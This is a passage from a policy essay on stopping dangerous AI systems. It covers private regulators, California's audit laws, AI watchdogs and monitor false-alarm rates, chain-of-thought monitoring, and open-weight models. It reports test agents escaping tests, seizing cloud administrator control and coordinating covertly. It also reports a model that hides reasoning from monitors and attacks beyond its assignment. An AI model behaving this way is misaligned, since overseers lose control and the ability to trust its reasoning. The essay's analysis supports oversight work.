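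She compares the scheme to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American securities brokers and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. FINRA can fine a broker, suspend it or expel it from the market, so the law can give a private watchdog the power to stop something. But FINRA has no competitors, so a broker that dislikes its decisions cannot move to a more lenient regulator.

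### Shopping for leniency

An AI developer in a regulatory market could switch regulators to escape an unfavorable finding. Hadfield wants regulators to make their data portable so that customers can switch easily, which is good for competition but also makes it easier to escape a finding. If a regulator had the power to halt a model, the law would have to stop the developer from switching until the case was resolved.

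Hadfield's main protection against lenient regulators is that they risk losing their licence, and with it all their customers. Suppose leniency brings a regulator an extra $20 million a year, and its licence is worth $100 million. Leniency is then profitable unless the government has at least a 20% chance each year of catching the regulator and revoking its licence.

A government may be able to judge regulators by their results where failures are common. For example, it can count the accidents of self-driving cars every month. But if the goal is to prevent a catastrophe, a lenient regulator may have as clean a record as a strict one for years. The government would then have to judge regulators by near misses or retest some of the models itself, and it would need many of the experts that the scheme is meant to spare it from hiring. Hadfield accepts that the scheme depends entirely on the government's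 ability to regulate the regulators.

Credit-rating agencies show what can go wrong. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that issued mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. According to the official US inquiry into the crisis, Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. Hadfield's scheme has an advantage because the government would judge the regulators by results, whereas American law barred the Securities and Exchange Commission from regulating the substance of ratings.

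Taking away a licence is also harder when few regulators exist. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, only four large firms audited most big American companies. In 2005 one of them, KPMG, admitted selling fraudulent tax shelters. Prosecutors let it pay $456 million and accept a monitor instead of standing trial. The Attorney General said a conviction could affect innocent workers and national markets. A handful of frontier developers might provide enough business for only three or four private regulators, and a government might hesitate to close one.

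Watchdogs can go easy on a developer without being corrupt. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories they want to keep working with, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The panel advising California suggests that state officials could assign evaluations to auditors, so developers would no longer choose their own.

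Pollution audits provide good evidence that how watchdogs are chosen, paid and checked affects how truthfully they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true ones were higher. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment in which some factories had auditors assigned at random, with a fixed fee from a common fund and rechecks of some readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and their factories polluted less. Rechecking an AI evaluation would be harder than measuring smoke again, but the state could still have a second team repeat some of the tests.

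If the state assigned auditors, competition would weaken because an auditor could no longer win customers with a better test. The state could preserve some competition by giving more work to auditors whose findings held up when others rechecked them.

### What the new laws and promises provide

California has started to build the market but does not yet require anyone to use it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. The table compares them with other recent measures.

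| Measure | Main terms | Who gains power to stop a system? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813, California | State recognition for expert verifiers, whom developers may choose to hire | Nobody |
| AB 1405, California | Auditors must register from January 2029 | Nobody |
| SB 315, Illinois | Annual audits from 2028 | Nobody through the audits alone |
| FRONTIER Act, proposed in Congress | Federal oversight of frontier AI | The Secretary of Commerce |
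| Embedded evaluators, promised in September 2026 | Outsiders work inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Nobody outside the companies |
| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | Voluntary internal controls and outside audits | Nobody outside the companies |

SB 813 creates "independent verification organizations", which are auditors the state has recognised as experts in assessing AI risks. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, lets them accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, but not fees that depend on the result. The state must set up procedures for suspending a verifier, for instance over a conflict of interest. Developers don't have to hire one. A company that does can mention the audit in court if someone sues it for harm, though the audit doesn't settle the case.

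The law requires each verifier to send the state an annual report on its methods, funding and governance, but not to report that a particular model is dangerous. A verifier could discover that a developer's agents were escaping from their tests, tell only the developer, and still comply.

AB 1405 has more detailed rules on auditors' independence. Auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work, or assign to an audit anyone who was responsible for its subject at the company during the previous 12 months. They must also keep their reports for at least ten years. The state can deregister an auditor that breaks the rules and refer the case to the Attorney General.

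Newsom brought some of the deadlines forward on 18 September. The state must now publish the criteria for verifiers by 1 May 2027 instead of the start of 2028. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* gives two different deadlines for opening the register of auditors, 1 May and 1 December 2027.

Illinois' annual audits would catch weak procedures, such as an untested shutdown mechanism, but would be much less likely to catch a three-day attack unless the auditor was there at the time.

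Broadband Breakfast reports that the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in areas that include third-party audits and incident reporting. On 19 November one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, published a summary of a revised version that would let states keep laws that protect the public more, but a week later the revised text had not been published. If Congress passed the original version, California might be unable to make its voluntary audits compulsory.

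Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to go further than these laws by letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic made the commitment on 12 September, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match it, the news agency ANI reported. Amodei proposed giving these evaluators the right to publish, which could embarrass a company into acting. But publication is slow, and an evaluator might have to withhold the details of an ongoing attack. Like a promise to pause, the promise to admit evaluators is also weak because the company can change it.

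The White House accord is weaker still. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* reports that President Trump said the technology leaders who signed it had agreed to "self-police". According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A board committee that took its job seriously could halt a dangerous project, but boards already have that power, and nobody can enforce the accord if a board fails to act.

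### When a test changes what it measures

Watchdogs also influence developers through the tests they publish. If developers know the questions, they can train a model to answer them without making it better at anything else, so an evaluator may prefer to keep the test secret. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, October 2026) simulates what happens when an evaluator keeps its test secret.

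The simulated market had six AI developers, an evaluator, a regulator, the media, four kinds of funder and 51 groups of customers, and it ran for 40 monthly rounds. In some runs, language models played the developers, the regulator and the funders, while in others all participants followed simple rules. Developers never saw exactly how a test weighted different skills, but they could learn from their scores and adjust their research spending.

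The simulation compared each model's score on a test with how well the model served the customers whose needs were closest to what the test measured. When the evaluator switched from public tests to private ones, the gap shrank on ten of the 13 tests but grew on the other three. In all ten pairs of runs with language models, the gap grew on those same three tests.

One test of clinical reasoning was supposed to depend mainly on medical knowledge, but its private version gave more credit for general reasoning, at which the simulated models were stronger. Their scores rose even though they had become no more useful to doctors. A watchdog that hides its questions should therefore also check that the hidden test still measures what it is meant to measure.

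This finding depends heavily on the design of the simulation. Dave and colleagues chose how the private tests would differ from the public ones and what customers wanted. When they counted only customers who cared most about safety, four of the 13 results reversed. They present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not a prediction of real markets. The simulation had only one evaluator, so it cannot show whether several would do better, and it did not test whether anyone could stop a dangerous system in time. A small side comparison of evaluators with conflicts of interest is more relevant to whether watchdogs can stay independent, but it had too few runs to settle much.

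### Exchanging emergency plans

Even watchdogs that find a danger early may not know what anyone else will do about it. Mengesha argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers' safety policies focus on preventing disasters and neglect how organisations would respond together if prevention failed. Those organisations might have to discuss a joint response for the first time during a crisis.

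Mengesha proposes a "Scenario Response Registry" run by a public authority. An independent panel would write a set of emergency scenarios. Developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would then file plans stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans and test the plans in drills. It could restrict access to the details, since a published plan might help an attacker.

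Suppose one scenario had been an attack on a hosting company by agents of unknown origin. Hugging Face might have planned to alert every large developer within two hours, and OpenAI might have planned to check all its running tests within four hours. In July 2026, OpenAI might then have traced the agents during the attack, a week earlier than it did. Even without a real attack, comparing the two plans could have exposed a problem, such as OpenAI having no reliable list of its running tests.

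Carrying out a plan may cost a developer much more than filing it, so a developer could promise to halt its best-selling model after a serious alert and then find reasons not to. Mengesha suggests that organisations could post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. Organisations with good plans could also get access to public computing power or government contracts. But if a halt costs a company $50 million a day, a $10 million bond won't change its decision. A company that can lose its bond also has a reason to file vague triggers, which the registry would need to reject.

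Mengesha expects companies to resist anyway, because precise triggers reduce their freedom to respond to competitors. Mengesha also cites experiments on climate cooperation in which people who were unsure where a catastrophic threshold lay contributed too little to prevent disaster, even though they wanted to cooperate. Telling others how you will respond may reduce that kind of uncertainty, but it doesn't show how close the danger is. The watchdogs' tests are meant to measure that.

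### Who acts on the evidence?

One view is that watchdogs should supply evidence and let somebody else decide whether to stop a system. There are good reasons for this. A developer may speak more openly to an evaluator who cannot shut down its product. An evaluator may also be more willing to report an uncertain finding if the report doesn't automatically halt a service that hospitals use. And if any one of five watchdogs could order a stop, the most cautious would in effect decide for everyone, as the table suggests, with 23% of harmless systems flagged.

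California's latest proposals follow this division. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes compulsory independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use, under standards set by the state. Hadfield was one of the four outside experts who advised on the proposals. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the state would license the verifiers and receive their unredacted findings. This would close the gap in SB 813.

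State officials could then order an immediate halt if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that would work, and lift it once the immediate danger had passed. The developer could challenge the order in court but would have to obey it in the meantime. CalMatters adds that the power is meant for cases where the company refuses to contain the system itself, and that the proposals would shorten the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

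None of this is law yet. On 23 November Newsom said his administration had drafted the legislation and wanted it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). Legislators were due back in Sacramento on 7 December.

Hadfield suggests a national registry as another way to turn evidence into action. Developers would have to register their most advanced models, and businesses would face penalties for buying access to an unregistered one. If the registry learned of a serious danger, it could suspend a model's registration. Customers' software could check the register before each use and stop if the model was suspended. This might halt a commercial model quickly, but it would not have halted OpenAI's July test, because the agents had no customers.

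Some watchdogs can get an AI system stopped without any official's help. Customers may leave after a newspaper story, an insurer may cancel a policy, and a cloud company may close an account after reading a researcher's report. These responses can be enough against slow harm, such as a hiring program that rejects qualified applicants for months. But they are unreliable in an emergency, and a developer that runs its own servers and carries little insurance may be able to ignore them for a while.

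The July attack is strong evidence that someone must be required to act on warnings. OpenAI's staff already knew about the agents' message board in June and let the test continue. If a dozen more watchdogs had told them the same thing, they might have changed their minds, but nothing would have obliged them to stop. An embedded evaluator could have helped much more if they had been able to report directly to an official who had to respond within hours, either by ordering a pause or by recording why none was necessary.

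## Can AI systems police other AI systems?

Officials can respond only to problems that somebody has noticed, and people cannot read everything AI agents do. Suppose a company's agents take 10 million actions a day, such as sending messages, running code and moving money. If each action takes 30 seconds to judge, the company would need about 12,000 reviewers working seven hours a day. Nearly everything they read would be harmless, and many harmful actions would be over before anyone reviewed them.

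An AI watchdog could check every action as it happens. Trestman's working draft on AI governance, *Open Watchbot Transparency*, adds that human supervisors get tired, may not understand technical work and cause unacceptable delays in fields such as cybersecurity. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), warns that groups of agents can overload their overseers faster than people can intervene. Some companies, including Hugging Face, already depend on automated defences.

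Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, said on NBC's *Meet the Press* on 27 September 2026 that a kill switch was "not enough" and that companies should also monitor advanced models and keep records of what they do. In October, FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* summarised this as a call for continuous, automated monitoring. Gates was thinking mainly of people who use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. According to Slashdot's *Bill Gates Says an AI 'Kill Switch' Isn't Enough* (2026), he did not think AI systems could yet seize computers and resist being shut down. He was only partly right, because OpenAI's agents had taken administrator control of some of the company's cloud systems in July, though OpenAI eventually shut them down. But his case for monitoring as well as a kill switch applies both to people who misuse AI and to AI systems that seize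 computers.

### Designs for an AI watchdog

The simplest design is a monitor inside the company that runs the agents. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* describes automated systems that track an agent's behaviour and either halt it or alert a person when something looks wrong. How much monitoring an agent needs depends on the stakes, whether its actions are reversible, and how freely it can choose tools and plan ahead. An agent that drafts biographies needs little monitoring, while one that transfers money may need a check before every payment.

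According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company uses significant computing power to monitor all external use of its GPT-6 Astra model that involves tools. It treats this monitoring as a second layer of protection behind alignment. The weakness of an internal monitor is that the company decides how to respond to its alarms. For example, OpenAI's staff let the test continue after the company's security monitor raised an alarm on 27 June.

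Trestman would open the inspection to outsiders. A "watchbot" is an AI agent that audits another system against a legal, ethical or technical standard. Companies would build their systems so that watchbots could inspect them thoroughly and publish what they find. People independent of the companies would maintain the bots' code, which would be public. Companies would join voluntarily to earn trust, so the scheme could start before any government acted. But a company with something to hide could stay out, and public code has the same weakness as a public test.

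In *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* (2016), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni propose "AI Guardians" with separate jobs. After a series of drone crashes, an interrogator would work out whether the cause was sabotage, bad design or faulty software. An auditor would check the decisions of a system that recommends treatment in intensive care. A monitor would travel with a self-driving car to make sure the car didn't learn to speed by copying other drivers. An enforcer would warn a military contractor that hackers kept breaking in. If the contractor ignored the warnings, the enforcer would alert the contractor's clients or suspend the contractor's security clearance. Most of these guardians investigate or advise, which suits slow problems better than emergencies.

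In *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* (2023), the science-fiction writer David Brin argues that rival AI systems should compete to expose each other's cheating, because only AI will be quick enough to catch it. Each system would need a verifiable identity tied to a physical location, which Brin compares to a driving licence. Rivals would have a reason to invent wrongdoing as well as to look for it, so somebody would still have to judge the accusations. The rivals would also need to see each other's work, and no competitor's AI could have seen inside OpenAI's test in July.

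Tomašev and colleagues would build the checks into a controlled market where agents trade with each other. Each agent would have a cryptographic identity linked to a legal owner, and a permanent ledger would record what it did. Agents with good reputations would get access to more of the market, and some might have to put up a deposit. Gateways would check whatever passed between the market and the outside world. These measures would make an agent's history easy to audit, but an agent with a good history could still commit one very harmful act. A $10,000 deposit would do little to deter an owner who could make $1 million from a dishonest deal.

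The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants a watchdog that isn't an agent at all. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts events without pursuing goals. One part generates theories that could account for the data, and another uses them to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. It could serve as a guardrail for an ordinary agent in three steps:

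1. The agent proposes an action, such as changing the settings of a hospital's network.
2. The Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action would cause various kinds of harm.
3. The guardrail blocks the action if the probability is above a limit that people have chosen.

Choosing the limit is difficult because even a low one can allow frequent harm. If the limit were one in a million and each of 10 million daily actions carried a risk just below it, the guardrail would allow them all, and about ten a day would cause harm.

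### One real alarm in a thousand

A monitor that checks 10 million actions a day must also very rarely flag harmless ones. Suppose ten of the actions are harmful, and the monitor catches 99% of harmful actions but also flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It would then raise about ten real alarms and 10,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in a thousand would be real.

This is the base-rate problem. If a share *p* of all actions is harmful, and the monitor flags a share *c* of the harmful actions and a share *f* of the harmless ones, the share of alarms that are real is

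*pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Catching more of the harmful actions would barely raise the share of alarms that are real. A monitor that caught every harmful action would add one real alarm every ten days. To make half the alarms real, its designers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from one in a thousand to about one in a million.

The same monitor becomes much more informative when harm is common, as it might be during an attack by hundreds of agents:

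| Harmful actions a day | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 10,000 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 10,000 | 50% |

Operators can also look for patterns among the alarms. If 100,000 agents take 100 actions each and false alarms fall at random, only about 15 harmless agents will set off three or more alarms in a day. One agent responsible for all ten harmful actions would set off about ten. Staff who investigated only agents with at least three alarms would have about 16 cases to examine, but they would miss the harmful actions if ten different agents took one each. In practice, false alarms don't fall at random, since an agent with an unusual but legitimate job may set them off all day.

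Another option is to have a second monitor recheck every alarm. If it dismissed 99% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the real ones, about 100 false and nine real alarms would remain. If each alarm took 15 minutes to examine, four people could check these in a day, whereas the original 10,000 would require about 360 people. This works only if the second monitor doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

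### What should a watchdog do by itself?

If only one alarm in a thousand is real, automatic stops are worthwhile only if stopping for a real alarm would prevent a loss more than a thousand times as large as the loss each stop causes.

Holding a payment for ten minutes might cost $1 and prevent a $5,000 theft. If only one hold in a thousand stopped a theft, a thousand holds would cost $1,000 and save $5,000, so the monitor could reasonably order them without human approval. Suspending a company's purchasing agent for a day might cost $20,000 and prevent a $1 million loss. At the same rate, a thousand suspensions would cost $20 million and save $1 million, so a person should look at the evidence first.

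Some safety systems have no time to ask for permission, such as automatic emergency brakes in cars, which would be pointless if they waited for the driver's approval. But Etzioni and Etzioni cite drivers' complaints that the brakes often stop cars without good reason, endangering nearby traffic. For AI agents, automatic stops are best suited to events that almost never have an innocent explanation, such as an agent in a sealed test reaching the internet.

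Automatic stops can also trigger each other. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, an article on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, describes a hypothetical disaster in July 2028 that starts with a minor bug at a large internet provider. Companies' agents respond by renting servers elsewhere. Agents at the other cloud firms mistake the rush for a cyberattack and lock out new customers. Some companies switch to their own servers, and the extra demand for electricity leads the power utilities' agents to order blackouts.

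The story is fiction, but it shows a weakness in the calculation above, which treats each stop as a separate event. A wrongful stop at one company may cause strange behaviour that triggers the next company's watchdog. Operators of essential services should therefore test their automatic defences together.

### Does the watchdog have to be aligned first?

If developers could build an AI system trustworthy enough to watch the others, they could presumably use the same methods to make the others trustworthy. An AI watchdog therefore seems to require that developers already know how to align AI systems, though it is meant as a safeguard in case alignment fails.

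One answer is that a watchdog can be simpler than the system it monitors and needs less access. A watchdog that only judges whether a payment should go ahead needs no access to the money. If it fails, it may approve a theft or block a legitimate payment, but it cannot empty the account itself. The Etzionis compare a guardian to a household circuit breaker, which is very reliable and much simpler than the electrical system it protects. The comparison works when a simple device can measure the danger, as a breaker measures current. But to recognise a fraudulent email, a watchdog may have to understand it about as well as the agent that wrote it.

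Developers could also choose a weaker model that they understand better as the watchdog. They have had longer to study an older model, and it is probably less capable of an elaborate deception. But it may not understand what a newer model is doing. The gap in capability will widen unless developers keep upgrading the watchdog, and they will have had less time to study each upgraded version.

Bengio and colleagues try to avoid this circularity by giving the watchdog no goals that could be misaligned. The Scientist AI would learn from a fixed set of data, without acting on the world to see what happened, and would keep no memory from one question to the next. Users could also ask it to predict events as if nobody would see its answer, so that it had no reason to influence those events. Its training would favour simple theories by halving a theory's initial probability for each extra bit of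 information needed to describe it. A theory that needed ten extra bits to describe a hidden aim would therefore start 1,024 times less likely than the same theory without that aim.

But even a system that only answers questions can affect the world. An election forecast may change how people vote, and several different forecasts might each come true if published. If a question assumes something impossible, probability theory no longer gives a single correct answer, so a hidden aim could influence which answer the system gives. Bengio and colleagues discuss both problems and say more research is needed on how goals might emerge. The factor of 1,024 also describes an ideal calculation, which a real neural network would only approximate. The Scientist AI is the most direct answer to the circularity objection, but the paper presents a research plan, so it cannot show that such a system would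 work as a guardrail.

Using a watchdog from a different developer might also help. It would be less likely to share a hidden defect with the system it watched, and its maker would have less reason to excuse that system's faults. But developers train their models on much of the same text with similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Two AI watchdogs may therefore miss the same problem, as human watchdogs can when they rely on the same source.

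More disturbingly, a watchdog might side with the agents it was watching. The article on Schneier's site cites research in which agents colluded and deceived the people in charge of them. In July, OpenAI's agents organised themselves without anyone telling them to, but they were all working on similar tasks, so this doesn't show that a separate model with a different job would have joined them.

These answers reduce how much operators have to trust a watchdog, but they still have to trust it to some extent. Operators can partly test whether it deserves that trust by planting harmless imitations of dangerous actions and counting how many it catches. They should also limit its powers, so that a bad watchdog can cause fewer wrongful stops and no other damage.

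### Reading a model's reasoning

Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Another AI system can read these steps and look for signs of trouble. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that this can be far more effective than watching only a model's actions and final answers. The written steps also help people reconstruct what happened. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that his team's investigation of the July attack would have been much harder without the agents' reasoning, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026).

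This evidence became less reliable with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing on 3 September 2026. OpenAI found a "substantial decrease" from previous models in how well monitors could use the model's reasoning, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

OpenAI also measured how well Astra could change its written reasoning when asked. A model that can do this might be able to leave out whatever a monitor is looking for. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (word fragments), Astra followed the instructions 60.9% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol managed it 16.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 Thinking only 1.7%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. Before Astra, OpenAI had thought this kind of control was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring.

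In some tests Astra wrote less reasoning when told that it was being monitored, and it sometimes escaped detection when OpenAI instructed it to. Most of these results show what the model can do under pressure, which may differ from what it normally does. OpenAI found Astra better aligned than Sol in other tests. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may have behaved better, but the monitor may also have raised fewer flags because Astra's reasoning revealed less.

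Britain's AI Security Institute found that in simulated cybersecurity tasks, Astra completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. Astra often acknowledged the limits of the task in its reasoning before exceeding them. A monitor that read the reasoning might have caught some of these attacks, even though Astra's reasoning is less informative overall.

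Astra's design may be part of the cause. Fortune (2026) reported that the model does some of its reasoning in a form other than ordinary language. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues objected that the original report had caused undue alarm, and said the company had limited its use of the technique.

But the problem affects more than one design. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) found that models that are better at predicting text can do more reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can also give a model more control over what it writes. OpenAI calls these abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but expects monitoring through written reasoning to get harder as models become more capable.

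Its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, fits that forecast. It was better than its predecessor at avoiding reasoning monitors in some tests, although monitors that saw both its reasoning and its actions could still catch some attempts at sabotage or escape. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* concludes that reasoning monitors have, or soon will have, little value where it matters most. That may be true of a very capable model that is trying to deceive people, but many failures involve no attempt to hide. An agent that misunderstands an instruction and starts deleting the wrong files may describe exactly what it is doing in its reasoning.

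The trend is still a strong reason not to rely on a model's written reasoning alone. Records of payments, network connections and file changes remain useful when that reasoning is not, as long as the agents cannot alter them. OpenAI is also investigating monitors that examine a model's internal activity as it runs. None of the figures above measures how often a monitor raises false alarms in ordinary use, so they cannot show whether any monitor is accurate enough to shut systems down on its own.

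### Who would answer for its mistakes?

A court cannot usefully fine or imprison an AI watchdog that shuts down a hospital's system for no good reason. *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?* (Brin, 2023) suggests that AI systems themselves could be responsible and accountable. The Etzionis give that responsibility to the people who build and use AI systems, and want those people to be able to switch off both the working systems and the guardians. Their approach is more practical for now, because an owner can compensate the hospital's patients, while an AI system's loss of reputation does nothing for them. Tomašev and colleagues propose linking each agent to a legal owner, which would help victims find out whom to sue.

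The watchdog's authority should come from a rule that people have approved in advance. The rule would state what may trigger a stop, the most the watchdog may do without asking, and how soon a named person must confirm or lift the stop. A company could write such a rule for its own agents. Reid and colleagues point out that when several organisations share a platform, no single one controls the whole system, so they would have to agree on the rule. If the state wanted a watchdog to stop a company's agents without the company's consent, a legislature would have to authorise that.

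A regulator could also use AI watchdogs without giving them any power to stop systems. *Rewiring Democracy*, a book by Schneier and Nathan Sanders, describes AI agents that monitor a whole industry and show human inspectors where to look. The inspectors remain responsible for any order they give. This would be too slow to stop an attack that lasts minutes, but would suit gradual harm, such as a lending system that unfairly rejects applicants for months.

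Gates wants monitoring to cover people as well as machines. He thinks the law should require companies to keep records that let the authorities see how people use AI (Osmonbekov, 2026, *'A billion deaths'*). *AI could cause a billion deaths, safety concerns 'not a hoax'* (Rai, 2026) reports that he expects this to add some cost without dramatically slowing development. Such records could expose someone designing a virus, but they would also contain other people's medical worries, legal problems and political plans. If only one in every 1,000 people flagged were a real threat, the other 999 would be innocent. An alarm from an AI watchdog might justify pausing a dangerous request, but officials should need more evidence before they read the rest of the user's records.

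## Can a regulator reach AI that is spread across companies, countries and open models?

An official with good evidence that an AI is dangerous still has to reach the machines running it. In June 2026 one letter was enough because Anthropic controlled all access to the two models. The official would have needed many letters if a dozen companies in several countries had been running them, and letters could not have stopped every copy if Anthropic had published the parameters.

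### Where a stop takes hold

The table adapts Perez's list of places where somebody can halt an agent, and adds the user's account and the service the agent is acting on.

| Where the stop applies | Who can apply it | What may keep running | Does it work on a published model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Its provider | Instructions the agent has already received | Not on other people's copies |
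| The user's account | The company that issued it | The user's accounts elsewhere | Only where the copy needs an account |
| The agent's server | The customer or cloud host | The same program, restarted on another server | Yes, if somebody can find the server |
| The chips | Whoever runs the data centre | Work on other chips | Yes, if somebody can find the chips |
| The affected service | A bank, hospital or website | Attacks on everyone else | Yes |
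| The power supply | The utility or data centre | Everything with power from elsewhere | Yes, if somebody can find the building |

Cutting the power can also destroy the logs that investigators need. Perez notes that the July attack revealed another place to intervene, the shared store through which OpenAI's agents exchanged messages. None of the forty laws and policies in his survey covers such channels, although closing a channel may disrupt a group of agents more than halting them one at a time.

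The law can also give the duty to act to a company that lacks the means. Suppose a firm buys a high-risk AI system for sorting hospital patients, changes it substantially and sells it under its own name. Under the EU's AI Act, that firm replaces the original maker as the system's provider, even if the maker still runs the underlying model on its own servers. The maker must give the new provider information and technical access, but mainly so the new provider can show that the system meets the Act's requirements. The Act also lists who must notify whom about a dangerous system, but it doesn't require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped.

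Many companies would struggle to stop even the agents they control. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* cites a survey by the software company Kiteworks of 459 security and compliance professionals. The survey found that 79% of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, more than the 60% Kiteworks had forecast.

### From one company's servers to anyone's

Suppose a regulator wants to stop a model that can break into hospital networks. As long as only the developer runs it, one order ends everyone's access. If the developer also licenses it to three cloud companies, the regulator needs four orders, perhaps under the laws of several countries.

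Once the parameters are public, the regulator could try to have them removed from the sites where people download models, but Perez found no instrument addressed to those sites. Even if the removal succeeded, people would already have copies. If 100,000 people had downloaded the model and 99% of them deleted it, 1,000 people would still have it and could make more copies. Parameters can also become public without the developer's intent. Those of Meta's first Llama model leaked within days of its debut in 2023, according to *The AI power paradox* (2023), an essay co-written by Mustafa Suleyman, who then led the developer Inflection AI.

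But someone who has a copy of a large model may not be able to run it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory, while a typical laptop has 16 or 32. Most people who wanted to run one would have to rent a server with several specialised chips, and the cloud host could cut them off. Smaller models are harder for a regulator to reach. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI is already on phones, laptops and networks, and that someone would have to find all of it before shutting it down.

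A runaway process also needs more computing power as it grows. One server might support a few dozen agents, so a group of thousands would have to rent more servers or break into them. Renting would give cloud hosts a chance to notice the growth. Hijacked servers are harder to find because their owners may not know anything is wrong.

### What the lag gives a regulator

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones, so a dangerous ability usually appears first on servers that a regulator can reach. How long it stays only there is uncertain. In 2023 *The AI power paradox* predicted that the most advanced models would become available in open form after two or three years. The research group Epoch AI estimated a lag of about a year in 2024 and an average of about three months in 2025. The 2026 Singapore Consensus put the lag at three to 12 months, depending on the capability. These estimates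 measure different things, so they don't establish a steady decline, but a regulator would be unwise to count on more than a year.

The time before open models catch up is most useful for preparing defences. If a new closed model finds a serious flaw in hospital software in January and open models can find it by July, hospitals have six months to install a fix. Estimates of the lag generally start from the closed model's release, so a regulator with access to models still in internal use would have longer, perhaps by several months.

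A long halt to closed AI development could let open-weight models catch up. If open-weight models are three months behind and the government stops all closed development for six months, the most capable model might soon be an open-weight one, which nobody can withdraw. This might not happen if open developers depend on learning from closed models, because the halt would then slow them too.

The case for testing a model is strongest just before its developer publishes the parameters, because nobody can reverse publication. But delaying publication has drawbacks. In July, Hugging Face needed an open-weight model to investigate the attack after commercial models refused to help.

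### Would the regulator have to control everything?

The economist Robin Hanson argues on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that regulation of powerful AI would have to keep widening, with no obvious limit. He estimates that the cost of having AI answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year over the last four years, with a range of threefold to thirtyfold. At the tenfold rate, a set of questions that costs $1 million to answer today would cost $1,000 in three years. It would cost about $37,000 at the slowest rate and about $37 at the fastest.

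More countries, companies and other organisations can afford powerful AI each year. To keep the same control over AI of a given power, a regulator would have to supervise all of them. It might begin with specialised chips and large data centres, then move on to ordinary computers. Hanson sees no clear boundary between AI and other software, and regulatory agencies tend to expand even when technology doesn't change. He therefore sees a real risk that an AI regulator would end up supervising most computing. It would also need authority over many nations, which he thinks amounts to a world government.

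Hanson's tenfold figure measures the falling cost of using AI, but he extends his argument to making, buying or renting it. A regulator can reach some of these activities more easily than others. When use gets cheaper, a developer may gain a million customers, but it can still cut them all off. When training gets cheaper, new developers appear, and the regulator has to reach them too. The estimates discussed earlier put the fall in training costs closer to threefold a year, so the regulator would have to widen its reach more slowly than Hanson's figure suggests. Open-weight models strengthen his argument, because their users can benefit from cheaper computing without depending on anyone who could cut them off.

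The main reply is that the most dangerous systems will still need scarce chips and large data centres. Aguirre's proposal in Keep the Future Human relies on this. Only a few companies make the necessary chips, so governments could supervise the largest projects without monitoring every laptop. If a model is dangerous mainly because it is more capable than anything the defenders have, only the most capable models need this supervision, because defenders can use better models to help contain older ones that have spread.

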